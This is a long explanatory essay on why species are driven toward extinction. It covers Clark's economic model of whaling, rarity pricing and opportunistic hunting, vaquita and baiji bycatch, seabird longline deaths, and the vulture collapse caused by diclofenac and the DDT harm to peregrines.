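Open access seems to explain why whales were overhunted, since a crew that spares a whale only leaves it for the next crew. But Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed in two articles in 1973 that even a company that owned all the whales might rationally choose to exterminate them. His result contradicted a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery, in which James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a sole owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

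Clark's owner thinks of whales as an investment. The owner can earn a return by leaving a whale alive to add to the population, or kill it and invest the profit elsewhere. Let $\delta$ be the discount rate, the yearly return the owner could get on other investments. Suppose first that a whale costs the same to catch however few there are, so every whale brings the same profit, $m$.

If the owner kills one extra whale today and invests the profit, it earns $\delta m$ a year from then on. In return, the owner gives up whatever that whale would have added to the sustainable catch, which is $F'(x)$ whales a year, worth $mF'(x)$. Killing the extra whale therefore pays whenever $\delta$ is greater than $F'(x)$. For logistic growth,

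$$F'(x) = r\left(1 - \frac{2x}{K}\right)$$

This return rises as the population shrinks, but it never exceeds $r$. If $\delta$ is greater than $r$, money earns more than whales at every population size, and the owner profits most by killing them all. If $\delta$ is smaller than $r$, the owner stops when the two returns are equal, at $x = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$.

Two hypothetical species each start with 200,000 animals, bring a profit of £10,000 per animal and belong to an owner who can earn 10% a year elsewhere. The slow breeder's population grows by at most 4% a year and the fast breeder's by at most 50%. The table gives the total value of each policy to the owner, which is the profit from the first cull plus the present value of all later catches. For simplicity, the first cull takes no time.

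| Policy | Slow breeder (4%) | Fast breeder (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kill all 200,000 now | £2.0 billion | £2.0 billion |
| Keep 100,000 and take the maximum sustainable yield | £1.2 billion | £3.5 billion |
| Keep 80,000 and take the yearly increase | £1.4 billion | £3.6 billion |

The slow breeder's maximum sustainable yield is only 2,000 animals a year, worth £20 million. Killing the whole herd and investing the £2 billion brings in £200 million a year, ten times as much. The fast breeder yields around 24,000 animals a year from a herd of 80,000, so its owner has good reason to keep it. If the slow breeder's owner could earn just 3% elsewhere, the herd would survive, but it would shrink from 200,000 animals to only 25,000.

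The owner in this calculation is indifferent to the animals, since their survival counts only as future income. The same indifference leads the owner to keep a herd well in one case and exterminate it in the other. Munro and Sumaila note that economists can easily add an "existence value", the worth people place on a species existing at all. This can stop the killing even where costs never rise, but they expect a private owner to give it very little weight.

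### Why the last animals are usually safe

Whales do cost more to catch as they thin out. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of catching one when $x$ are left. An extra living whale now benefits the owner in two ways, because it breeds and because it makes other whales easier to find. The owner should stop reducing the stock where the two returns together equal the discount rate:

$$F'(x) + \frac{-c'(x)F(x)}{p - c(x)} = \delta$$

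Munro and Sumaila give Clark's 1973 condition for hunting a species to extinction. Extinction is economically optimal if the last animal is still worth more than it costs to catch ($p - c(0) > 0$) and the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum growth rate ($\delta > 2r$).

The 2 comes from adding the two returns. The first, from breeding, is never more than $r$. The second is also at most $r$ if the cost of catching a whale rises ever more steeply as whales become scarcer. A discount rate above $2r$ therefore exceeds the combined return at every population size. For a discount rate between $r$ and $2r$, the answer depends on how fast costs rise.

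An impatient owner can easily meet the second requirement with an animal that breeds as slowly as a whale. The animals usually survive because the first requirement isn't met. In the example of the open ocean, a whale costs £10,000 to catch when 50,000 are left, £1 million when 500 are left, and £500 million when only one is left. An owner would stop hunting long before then, however high the discount rate. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn 1982) makes this point against an earlier model by Vernon Smith, in which slow breeders were doomed. If the cost of catching an animal rises without limit as the stock approaches zero, it is always worth leaving some of the stock alone, even if it hardly breeds.

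Sinn allows two exceptions. Animals that gather in large groups may stay cheap to catch down to the last few. A species may also need a minimum number to survive, in which case hunters can reduce it below that number while hunting is still profitable, and it will die out even if they then stop. Passenger pigeons may have met both conditions. *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (2014) extends the first exception to species that retreat into a smaller area as they decline. These animals stay about as dense as before where they remain, so hunting them to extinction can be profitable even if their price rises little or not at all.

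Economists still disagree about how often real fisheries are at risk. In 2007 Quentin Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* that a profit-maximising owner would keep the stock above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and would not drive it extinct even at high discount rates. Their catch formula was more general than Gordon's: $h = qE^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how strongly the catch falls when the stock does, and $\alpha$ is below 1 if doubling the fleet less than doubles the catch. Clark and colleagues replied with an analysis that set $\alpha$ to 1, and Grafton and colleagues objected to that restriction. In a second reply, Clark and colleagues used the general formula and showed that extinction is never optimal if $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 1, but that if the sum is 1 or less, it can be optimal for some prices, costs and discount rates.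 Grafton and colleagues had estimated a sum of exactly 1 for one of the fisheries in their study.

That estimate counts against their claim, but not decisively. A sum of 1 with $\alpha$ below 1 means that a very small fleet can still make money from a very small stock, because the first few boats are so productive. Smith had made the same assumption, and Sinn had objected, asking why each fisherman should catch less when there are more fishermen but the same number of fish. Crowding might explain the smaller catches on a busy fishing ground, but hardly when one or two boats are looking for the last few fish.

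### When rarity raises the price

All of this assumes that an animal fetches the same price however rare it is. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) changed that assumption in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*. If buyers pay more for rarer animals, and the price rises faster than the cost of finding one, the model has two break-even points. Hunters reduce a large population to the upper point and stop. Between the two points hunting loses money, so the animals recover. Below the lower point hunting becomes profitable again, and each kill makes the next animal more valuable. Courchamp and colleagues named this the anthropogenic Allee effect, after the natural Allee effect that may have contributed to the passenger pigeon's extinction.

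Hunters killed the last known pair of great auks to fill a dealer's order. The white abalone, a shellfish that Californians eat as a delicacy, declined by more than 99.99% while its price rose sharply. Hunters have paid more than 400,000 US dollars at auction to shoot a rare wild sheep. Soon after biologists described a new turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti, collectors were paying up to 2,000 dollars for one, and the species is now nearly extinct in the wild.

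These cases show that rare animals are often expensive, but the theory requires more than that. Prices usually rise when supply falls, and hunting continues only if they stay above its costs. Courchamp and colleagues admit that a real test would have to track how demand for a species changes as it gets rarer. They also looked at 89 illegally traded species that governments had moved to the strictest level of protection under CITES, the treaty on international wildlife trade. For 23 of them, illegal trade peaked within about a year of the change. Buyers may have wanted the species more because it was officially rare, but dealers may also have been stocking up before enforcement tightened.

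If the theory is right, a large population is less safe than Courchamp and colleagues thought. In *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct*, Holden and McDonald-Madden (2017) found that a population that starts well above the lower break-even point can still fall below it when even a very low minimum price is added to the model. Hunters whose numbers grew in good years don't all leave as soon as profits disappear, and they may reduce the population below that point before they go.

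The blue whale's rarity did not make its oil more valuable to buyers. Manufacturers made whale oil into margarine and soap, and could use vegetable oil instead.

### Rare animals taken in passing

The cost of searching protects a rare animal only if hunters have to search for it separately. *Opportunistic exploitation* (Branch, Lobo and Purcell, 2013) describes how hunters first pursue the most valuable species until it becomes rare, then turn to a more common and less valuable one, but still kill any of the valuable animals they come across. Sales of the common species cover the cost of the trip, so finding the rare one costs almost nothing extra.

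Poachers wiped out the black rhinos of Zambia's Luangwa Valley by hunting them alongside elephants. Thurner (2021), in *Key factors that exacerbate declines in exploited multispecies systems*, recounts that the rhinos had become too scarce for poaching them alone to pay, but hunting both species was profitable. As the rhinos dwindled, elephants became the main target, and poachers kept coming to the valley.

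Thurner also simulated the process, with hunters working a grid of 100 sites for 300 years and each taking at most one animal per trip. Thurner chose settings that made a rare species' population fall by about 60% on average when it was the only species hunted. When a second species, twice as common and half as valuable, was also worth hunting, the rare animals declined further, by about as much as they did when their price rose with rarity. But the number of hunters depended on the total value of the animals, so doubling that value by adding the second species also doubled the number of hunters. Some of the extra decline must come from the additional hunters, and the rest from cheaper searching. A second species worth hunting might well attract more hunters in a real valley too, but the two effects call for different remedies.

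Antarctic whaling followed the same pattern. Fleets could keep operating by hunting fin whales long after blue whales had become too scarce to support them, and a crew that saw a blue whale while looking for fins would kill it. The rules encouraged this because, from the 1940s until 1972, the whaling nations set a single Antarctic limit in "blue whale units", with one blue whale counting as two fins or six seis. A gunner could therefore fill a unit by killing one blue whale instead of chasing two fins. Unlike the accidental drowning of dolphins in tuna nets, this killing was still harvest, because the crew wanted the blue whale and used it.

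### Why the whales survived

In 1946, fifteen whaling nations signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission to set quotas and keep whaling sustainable. But Clapham writes that the members used every uncertainty about whale numbers to resist lower quotas. A proposal for independent observers came up in 1955 but did not pass until 1972.

The Soviet Union had a particular reason to oppose observers, because its fleets killed 534,119 whales between 1948 and 1979 and left 178,726 of them out of their reports. They reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere but had killed more than 48,000. The economic models don't explain these fleets very well, because Soviet crews worked to meet planners' production targets, which can keep a ship hunting after a company would have called it home.

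Elsewhere the industry declined much as Gordon's model predicts. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s because there were too few whales left for it to be profitable. The commission did not protect Antarctic blue whales until the middle of that decade, when they were nearly gone. Rising costs did save the last of them, but only a few hundred remained out of 239,000, and a disease or a few more years of Soviet hunting might have wiped them out.

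The commission did not vote for a general ban until 1982, when the necessary three-quarters majority agreed to set all commercial quotas to zero from 1986. Some of the countries behind the vote, such as Australia and the United States, had already ended their own whaling, so they gave up little. Campaigners had by then made whales a symbol of the environmental movement, and many voters cared about them for reasons unrelated to oil. Norway, Iceland and Japan found ways round the ban and kept whaling, but on a far smaller scale.

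Many whale populations have recovered since. Mongabay's *Whales still aren't eating all the fish* (2025) reports that most Southern Ocean humpbacks and eastern Pacific gray whales are back within the range of estimates for their pre-whaling numbers. The Antarctic Environments Portal still lists the Antarctic blue whale as critically endangered.

The sei whale is the latest to improve, and the IUCN moved it from endangered to vulnerable in the Red List update of December 2026. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports IUCN estimates of about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s and about 45,000 now, which may still be 50 to 70% below the number in 1956. Tripling in fifty years is growth of a little over 2% a year. The whales' maximum growth rate may be higher, since ships and fishing gear still kill some of them, but an owner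 who could earn 5% elsewhere would have considered the sei whales of 1975 a poor investment.

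## Porpoises and dolphins drowned in nets set for fish

The last Antarctic blue whales survived partly because it cost too much to look for them. Animals that drown in nets set for other species have no such protection, because nobody is looking for them. Biologists use the term bycatch when fishing gear catches, and often kills, animals the crew did not intend to catch. Bycatch has probably wiped out the baiji, a dolphin of the Yangtze river, and has helped reduce the vaquita, a porpoise of the Gulf of California, to about ten animals.

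### Counting the vaquita

The vaquita grows to about a metre and a half and lives only at the northern end of the Gulf of California, in Mexico. Fishermen there work from small open boats and use gillnets, walls of thin nylon mesh that hang in the water. A fish pushes its head through the mesh and snags its gills when it tries to back out. A vaquita tangles its head or flippers, can't reach the surface, and drowns. Vaquitas die in nets set for shrimp and in nets set for totoaba, an endangered fish. Totoaba can grow larger than vaquitas, so mesh that holds a totoaba will also hold a vaquita.

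Biologists have had to change their methods as vaquitas became harder to find. The figures in brackets are 95% ranges.

| Survey | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Counts from a ship sailing set lines | nearly 600 alive |
| 2008 | Ship counts and underwater click detectors | 245 alive (68–884) |
| 2015 | Ship counts and click detectors | about 60 alive, later revised to 100 (47–191) |
| 2016 | 2015 estimate, updated from click detectors | about 30 alive (8–96) |
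| 2018 | The same, corrected with sightings | about 9 alive (6–19) |
| 2019 and 2021 | Experts' judgement of sightings | roughly 10 seen each time |
| May 2023 | Experts' judgement of sightings | 8–12 seen |
| May 2024 | Experts' judgement of sightings | 6–8 seen |
| September 2025 | Experts' judgement of sightings | 7–10 seen |

The click detectors work because vaquitas navigate by sound and click almost continuously. *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)* (Jaramillo-Legorreta, Cardenas-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid of 46 listening sites that biologists monitored every summer from 2011. The average detector picked up 4.37 clicks a day in 2011 and 0.052 in 2018, a fall of 99%.

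Applying that decline to the 2015 estimate suggested that only four vaquitas were left in 2018, but observers had seen at least seven in 2017 and six in 2018. Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues had simulated 10,000 possible histories of the population, and they threw out every history with fewer animals than observers had seen in either year. The 2,388 that remained implied about nine vaquitas in 2018, and about 100 rather than 60 in 2015.

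In 2019 fishermen removed so many detectors that biologists could no longer calculate a trend. Since then observers have reviewed their sightings together after each survey and agreed on how likely each possible total is. Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues (2025) report in *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025* that observers that year gave a 67% probability to having seen between seven and ten different vaquitas. The true number may well be higher, because in the wind and swell of much of that survey they had only about a 20% chance of spotting a vaquita directly in the ship's path. They saw at least one calf. There has been no full survey since, but Carrasco (2026) reports in *Conanp reporta avistamiento de tres vaquitas marinas; no pudieron fotografiarlas* that people on a training cruise saw three vaquitas in 2026.

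### The price of a swim bladder

Mexico banned totoaba fishing in 1975. Buyers in China value the fish's dried swim bladder as a luxury food and a medicine, and they turned to totoaba after Chinese fishermen had nearly wiped out a similar fish on their own coast. In the 2010s, investigators reported that the bladders sold in China for 20,000 US dollars or more per kilogram. Fishermen in the Gulf received only part of that, but they could still earn more from a few totoaba than from months of legal fishing.

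The timing suggests that this trade did great damage. Between 1997 and 2008, when shrimp nets and other legal gillnets were the main danger, the vaquita declined by 7 or 8% a year if the central estimates are right. Illegal totoaba fishing returned in about 2010, and from 2011 to 2015 recorded clicks fell by 34% a year. *Exploring Trade-Offs between Fisheries and Conservation of the Vaquita Porpoise (Phocoena sinus)* gives a projection from 2009 in which adult numbers fall by 96% in thirty years without any protection. The actual population seems to have fallen by about that much in ten years. The 2008 population estimate is very imprecise, but the click data don't depend on it.

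In 2015 the Mexican government banned gillnets throughout the vaquita's range for two years and spent $74 million compensating fishermen. It later made the ban permanent. Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues found no sign that the decline slowed from 2015 to 2018, when it averaged about 46% a year. Between March 2016 and March 2019, people found ten vaquitas that had died in gillnets, about as many as were still alive. The ban could stop law-abiding shrimp fishermen, but totoaba crews were already breaking the law, and the price of totoaba was high enough to make the risk worthwhile.

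A vaquita's death is a side effect of fishing, since a fisherman would lose nothing if the animal escaped. But the government's ban, which closed fishing grounds to protect the vaquita, gave fishermen a new reason for hostility, because they would have been better off if the species had never existed. There is little evidence that many acted on that reason. Fishermen did take the detectors, but they may have wanted the equipment or wished to avoid surveillance.

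### The baiji

The baiji lived in the middle and lower Yangtze and a neighbouring river in eastern China. According to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Yangtze River Dolphin (Baiji)*, there were about 400 in 1980, but surveyors counted 13 between 1997 and 1999. The last confirmed records are of a pregnant female that stranded in November 2001 and an animal photographed in May 2002.

In late 2006 an international team searched the baiji's whole historical range in the main channel of the Yangtze, from near the Three Gorges Dam to Shanghai. They spent six weeks on two research vessels, looking through binoculars and listening with underwater microphones, and found none. They admitted that they might have missed one or two, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Yangtze dolphin extinct, experts say*. They are unlikely to have missed many more, because they also counted about 400 finless porpoises,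 which are smaller than baijis. Interviews in 27 fishing communities in 2008 produced little evidence of survivors.

Samuel Turvey and colleagues reported the results in *First human-caused extinction of a cetacean species?* (2007), concluding that the baiji was likely to be extinct, probably because of bycatch. (Cetaceans are whales, dolphins and porpoises.) Yangtze fishermen used gillnets, electric shocks and rolling hooks, which are long lines of sharp, closely spaced hooks that snag passing fish. Fishing gear caused at least half of the known baiji deaths in the 1970s and 1980s. That share is only a rough guide to the causes of the decline, because fishermen who had killed a protected animal had good reason to hide the body, and any failure to breed would have left no bodies to count. The IUCN specialists also blame the wider degradation of the river. August Pfluger, one of the expedition's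 organisers, doubted that pollution was responsible, and called the Yangtze highly but not "toxically" polluted.

China banned fishing in key waters of the Yangtze basin for ten years from 2021. There were 1,012 Yangtze finless porpoises in 2017, according to People's Daily Online's *Yangtze finless porpoise* (2026), and 1,426 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's efforts to conserve Yangtze finless porpoise draw global volunteer engagement* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state. One would expect an increase if fishing had been the main problem, but the ban also left the porpoises more fish to eat, and the government was reducing pollution at the same time.

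The Red List classifies the baiji as critically endangered, with the added label "possibly extinct", rather than as extinct. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) therefore leaves the baiji's family out of its total of extinct families.

From the late 1970s, China had several river reserves and laws against harmful fishing, but officials could seldom enforce the rules. Specialists disagreed for years about whether to protect baijis in the river or move them to an oxbow lake. Campaigners drew up a budget and a detailed plan for the lake from 2004, but by then there were no baijis left to move.

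### Why rarity does not slow the killing

A hypothetical bay holds 600 porpoises, whose numbers would grow by 4% a year if people left them alone. Hunters who wanted porpoise meat would give up once porpoises became too scarce to cover the cost of finding them, as most Antarctic whalers did with whales.

Suppose instead that nobody wants porpoises, but 200 boats set nets in the bay for shrimp. A day's shrimp sells for £600 and costs £500 to catch. Each year the nets drown one porpoise in ten, so the population shrinks by 6%.

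| Year | Porpoises alive | Drowned in a year | Profit per boat per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 60 | £100 |
| 25 | 128 | 13 | £100 |
| 50 | 27 | 3 | £100 |
| 75 | 6 | fewer than 1 | £100 |

The fleet's profit depends only on shrimp, so the crews have no reason to leave as the porpoises disappear. If the fishing is sustainable for the shrimp, it can continue indefinitely, and a porpoise in year 75 is as likely to drown as one in year 0. The deaths also become harder to notice. At the start, each boat drowns a porpoise about every three years, but by year 50 it drowns one about every seventy years, and most skippers have never caught one.

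The same economics applied to the blue whales that crews killed while hunting fin whales, except that the porpoise is worth nothing to the people who kill it. The example assumes that nets cover the whole bay. Any porpoises that live where nobody fishes may survive.

Barbara Taylor, a biologist who took part in the baiji search and later led vaquita surveys, contrasted bycatch with whaling, which she said was out of control but caused no extinctions. She told Live Science in *Dolphin Species Goes Extinct Due to Humans* that accidental deaths are "much less visible to people" and "much more insidious". The comparison somewhat overstates the danger of bycatch relative to hunting, because great whales range across whole oceans, while the baiji lived in only two rivers and the vaquita lives in one corner of a gulf. Hunters did exterminate Steller's sea cow, which also had a tiny range by the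 end.

### Albatrosses and cheap remedies

Bycatch kills seabirds on a much larger scale. Longline vessels trail lines that can be tens of kilometres long and carry thousands of baited hooks. Albatrosses and petrels seize the bait before it sinks, swallow the hook and drown when the line pulls them under. Orea Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Global seabird bycatch in longline fisheries* (2011) that longline fishing kills at least 160,000 seabirds a year, and perhaps more than 320,000. Albatrosses can't easily replace such losses. A wandering albatross doesn't usually breed until it is about ten, and a pair raises at most one chick every two years.

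Crews can prevent most of these deaths without giving up fishing. They can tow a rope with bright streamers above the hooks to scare birds away, add weights so the bait sinks faster, or set the lines at night, when most albatrosses feed less. Around South Georgia, regulators required such measures and closed the toothfish fishery in summer, when the birds breed. Recorded seabird deaths in the licensed fishery fell from several thousand a year in the late 1990s to almost none within a decade. Namibia made bird-scaring lines compulsory in 2015, and Nelda Da Rocha and colleagues later estimated that seabird deaths in its hake longline fishery had fallen by about 98%.

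Skippers also have a selfish reason to cooperate, because a hook that has caught a bird or lost its bait won't catch a fish. So even slight concern for albatrosses is enough to protect them where someone checks that crews use the equipment. But few vessels on the high seas carry independent observers, and most albatross species are still threatened.

Saving vaquitas would cost fishermen more, because they would have to replace their gillnets. CIRVA (2026), the international committee of scientists that advises Mexico on the vaquita, says that in 1999 it recommended immediate work on alternative gear. It later urged the government to move shrimp crews to small trawl nets, and in 2015 it objected that compensation paid fishermen to stay ashore rather than to switch gear. That year, visiting experts found "multiple and serious problems" in the gear trials. In June 2025 the committee was still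 asking for a working programme to develop nets that don't kill vaquitas.

Sinking concrete blocks, a cruder method, worked better. In 2022 the Mexican navy placed 193 blocks with projecting hooks in the small area where vaquitas spend most of their time. The hooks snag gillnets, which gives fishermen a reason to stay away even if they don't care about vaquitas. Gillnetting there appears to have fallen by more than 90%, according to a news story that the Wyland Foundation (2023) republished. The blocks can't explain the whole improvement, since surveys in 2019 and 2021 had already suggested that the vaquita's steep decline was over. The protected area, including a later extension, covers only 12% of the vaquita's 2015 range, and a fifth of the sightings in 2025 were outside it.

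Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues cite genetic simulations in which even ten vaquitas have a high chance of recovery if no more die in gillnets. But in October 2026 Mexico cut the area of its gillnet ban by about 86%, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026). The president said the change would help fishing communities, as Reuters reported in *Mexico shrinks protected area as world’s rarest porpoise battles extinction* (2026). The year before, CIRVA had broadly accepted a smaller zone of 4,884 square kilometres, partly because nobody could police the existing one, but an 86% cut appears to go much further. CIRVA had also advised enlarging the strictly protected area at the centre, and warned that without safer nets, the only effective protection seemed to be more hooked blocks over a wider area.

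## Vultures, falcons and poisons meant for something else

In the 1990s and early 2000s, livestock owners in South Asia killed nearly all of the region's vultures by giving sick cattle a painkiller called diclofenac. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure, and for about ten years nobody knew that the drug was the cause. Unlike a fisherman who finds a drowned porpoise in his net, the owners did not know they had killed anything.

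### The disappearance of the vultures

The white-rumped vulture was once possibly the most abundant large bird of prey in the world. India may have had more than 50 million vultures of all kinds (Frank and Sudarshan 2024, *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*). Farmers relied on them to clear away dead cattle, which Hindus do not eat and Muslims eat only if they were slaughtered under halal rules. Vultures can strip a cow to its bones within 40 minutes. In 1985 the vulture expert David Houston wrote that the white-rumped vulture's ability to live alongside people "probably makes it the least vulnerable of all vultures" (quoted by the British Ornithologists' Union).

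In 1996 observers found only half as many nesting pairs of vultures in Keoladeo National Park, outside Delhi, as the 353 recorded there in 1984. When Vibhu Prakash of the Bombay Natural History Society told colleagues about the decline, several replied that they had seen the same thing and had assumed it was a local problem. Prakash and others then repeated the vulture counts they had made along set roads in the early 1990s. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* (Prakash, Bishwakarma and colleagues, 2012) reports that by 2007 the white-rumped vulture had fallen to 0.1% of its earlier numbers, and the Indian and slender-billed vultures together had fallen to 3.2%.

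People suspected a new disease, a build-up of pesticides, and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries. According to Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug*, a paper blaming pesticides was nearly published in 1999, but by then a virus seemed more likely.

### How biologists found the cause

The Peregrine Fund, an American organisation that breeds and studies birds of prey, began a project in Pakistan in 2000. Thousands of vultures were still alive there, and the government, unlike those of India and Nepal, allowed biologists to export tissue for testing. Munir Virani, a member of the team, describes the search in an interview with Bhushal (2026), *How South Asia's vultures were rescued from the brink of extinction*.

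Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues (2004) reported the result in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*. They examined 259 dead vultures and found a white crust of uric acid, a sign of kidney failure, covering the internal organs of 219. Using the freshest bodies, they ruled out heavy metals, pesticides and the viruses known to damage birds' kidneys. Since the vultures lived on dead livestock, the team asked 74 vets and drug sellers which medicines farmers were using. Only one, diclofenac, was both poisonous to kidneys and easily absorbed by mouth. The team found it in all 25 of the vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 that had died of other causes.

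They also fed captive vultures meat from buffalo and goats that had received diclofenac. The doses below are in milligrams of the drug per kilogram of the vulture's body weight. The normal dose for livestock is 2.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

| Dose the vulture ate | Vultures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 0.005–0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 10 |

The birds that died had the same kidney damage as the wild ones. Oaks and colleagues slaughtered the animals only four hours after the last of three daily injections, so the meat was probably more toxic than most of what a wild vulture would find. The experiment showed that eating a recently treated animal could kill vultures, but not that wild vultures ate such animals often enough to explain the decline.

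### One carcass in several hundred

Green, Newton and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines* that the observed vulture declines of 22 to 50% a year would follow if only between one in 760 and one in 130 carcasses held a lethal dose of diclofenac.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why. If a share $C$ of carcasses is lethal and a vulture eats $n$ meals a year, its chance of getting through the year without a lethal meal is

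$$(1 - C)^n$$

A vulture that eats every three days has about 120 meals a year. If one carcass in 760 is lethal, 15% of vultures die of poisoning each year, and if one in 130 is lethal, 60% do. Even 15% is more than the birds can replace. A pair raises at most one chick a year, and a white-rumped vulture population can probably grow by only about 10% a year in good conditions. Vultures also feed in flocks, so a single carcass can poison many of them.

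Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) later measured the contamination directly in *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*. They tested 1,848 livers from dead livestock in India and found diclofenac in 10%, often at low levels. Their model predicted that this much of the drug would reduce the white-rumped vulture population by 80 to 99% a year, whereas road counts a few years earlier had shown a fall of 48% a year. The prediction was too imprecise for that gap to mean much, and farmers may have been using more diclofenac by the time of the liver survey. There was still easily enough of the drug to account for the decline.

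### Bans and substitutes

India, Nepal and Pakistan banned the manufacture and import of veterinary diclofenac in 2006. By then, researchers had found that another painkiller, meloxicam, was safe for vultures, so farmers could give up diclofenac and still treat their cattle. But diclofenac remained legal for human use, and vets and farmers bought the human version. India responded in 2015 by banning large vials, which hold enough for a cow. Indian companies still make them, according to *Spotlight on Asia's vultures 20 years after game-changing drug ban*, by the British bird charity RSPB.

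Undercover researchers who asked pharmacies for cattle painkillers found that diclofenac still made up as much as 25% of sales in parts of Rajasthan where conservationists had not campaigned (Mallord, Ranade and colleagues, 2025, *The continued threat of toxic NSAIDs to critically endangered Gyps vultures*). Elsewhere, other toxic painkillers had partly replaced it, including aceclofenac, which turns into diclofenac in the body. India banned the veterinary use of aceclofenac and ketoprofen in 2023 and of nimesulide in December 2024 (Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, 2024). Nepal banned all three in April 2026 (Poudel, 2026, *Nepal bans three veterinary painkillers linked to vulture deaths*).

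Nepal and India banned diclofenac in the same year, with very different results. In Nepal, officials and conservationists persuaded vets, pharmacists and farmers to stop using it, and by 2012 it had disappeared from veterinary shops. White-rumped vultures there declined until that year, then increased by 12.7% a year until the latest survey in 2025, an almost fivefold rise. About 95% of adults now survive each year, according to the University of Cambridge.

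In India, where enforcement was weaker, the decline stopped but numbers have barely recovered. Road counts in 2022 put the white-rumped vulture at about a five-hundredth of its 1992 level. The Wildlife Institute of India (2025) found enough nests between 2023 and 2025 for at least 2,058 breeding Indian vultures, 1,780 white-rumped vultures and 40 slender-billed vultures. Vultures were still nesting at only 120 of 425 known historical sites. Some places are doing better, such as Bandhavgarh Tiger Reserve, where staff counted 172 vultures in 2021 and 388 in May 2026, according to The Hitavada's *BTR* (2026).

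### The people who died after the vultures

Without vultures, carcasses lay rotting near towns or ended up in rivers. Feral dogs and rats fed on the carcasses, but they eat less of each one than vultures do, and dogs spread rabies. Frank and Sudarshan estimated how many people died as a result.

"The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse" compares death rates between 1988 and 2005 in Indian districts whose habitat suited the affected vultures and districts where it did not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until farmers began giving cattle diclofenac in about 1994, then diverged. In the paper's preferred analysis, which allows each state its own trend, the collapse of the vultures raised the death rate in 2000–2005 by 0.48 per 1,000 people, or 4.7%. The paper's estimate is an average of 104,386 additional deaths a year in a sample covering 430 million people.

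That total is less certain than it looks. The preferred analysis uses the 153 districts with complete records. When Frank and Sudarshan included 324 districts, some with gaps in their records, and still allowed for differences between states, the estimated increase fell to between 0.16 and 0.26 per 1,000, and they could not rule out zero. But in towns the increase stayed at about 0.6 per 1,000 in the larger sample. Death rates also rose more in vulture districts with a lot of livestock, as expected if carcasses were the cause. The evidence that people died because the vultures disappeared is therefore fairly good, but the number of deaths is much harder to establish.

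The harm fell on the society that had caused it, but only partly on the people who used the drug. A farmer got a cheap treatment for a cow, while townspeople who had never owned one were more likely to be bitten by a rabid dog or drink dirty water. The farmer also had to get rid of his own dead cattle now. Shrimp fishermen gained nothing from the vaquita, but Indian farmers benefited from vultures and would have had a selfish reason to protect them if they had known the drug was killing them.

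### DDT and the peregrine falcon

Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss company Geigy, discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects, and farmers and health officials used it widely from 1945. Geigy's successor, Ciba-Geigy, introduced diclofenac in 1973.

DDT and DDE, the substance it breaks down into, dissolve in fat and last for years. An animal stores much of the DDT and DDE it eats, and a predator then takes in what each of its prey has stored. At Clear Lake in California, officials killed gnats with DDD, a close relative of DDT, at a concentration of about 0.02 parts per million in the water. Biologists later found around 5 parts per million in the plankton and 1,600 in the fat of western grebes, which eat fish. The concentration in the grebes' fat was 80,000 times that in the water. The lake's grebe colony shrank from about 1,000 pairs to about 30.

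In Britain, owners of racing pigeons complained in 1960 that there were too many peregrine falcons. The biologist Derek Ratcliffe led a national survey in response and found that the falcons were vanishing. By 1963 they occupied fewer than half of their pre-war territories. Ratcliffe had also noticed broken eggs in their nests. He measured and weighed old eggshells in museums and private collections, and showed in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (1967) that peregrine shells had become almost a fifth lighter for their size from about 1947, soon after farmers began using DDT. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found similar thinning in America the following year. Captive kestrels that were fed DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, also laid eggs with thinner shells. DDE reduces the calcium that reaches the forming shell, so a parent may crush the egg by sitting on it.

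Poisoned seed may have contributed more than thin eggshells to the British collapse. Eggshells began thinning in the late 1940s, but peregrine numbers did not fall sharply until after 1956, when farmers started coating seed with aldrin and dieldrin, which are much more poisonous than DDT. Pigeons ate the seed and falcons ate the pigeons. Ian Newton, who studied British birds of prey for decades, thought these chemicals caused most of the decline by killing adults. DDT probably mattered more in North America, where searchers in 1964 found no breeding peregrines at any of 133 former nesting sites in the east.

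The United States banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972. The Peregrine Fund, founded in 1970 to save the peregrine falcon, bred birds in captivity and released thousands of them with its partners. The government removed the peregrine from the endangered species list in 1999. Britain restricted dieldrin in stages from the early 1960s, and its peregrines are now more numerous than before the Second World War.

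Britain's Air Ministry had also killed peregrines deliberately. During the Second World War, it had about 600 of them shot or trapped because they might catch pigeons carrying messages from aircrew, but the falcons largely recovered within about ten years. Farmers who had nothing against peregrines did far more damage over the next decade, although the cull was brief and covered only part of the country.

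### Killing insects and killing birds

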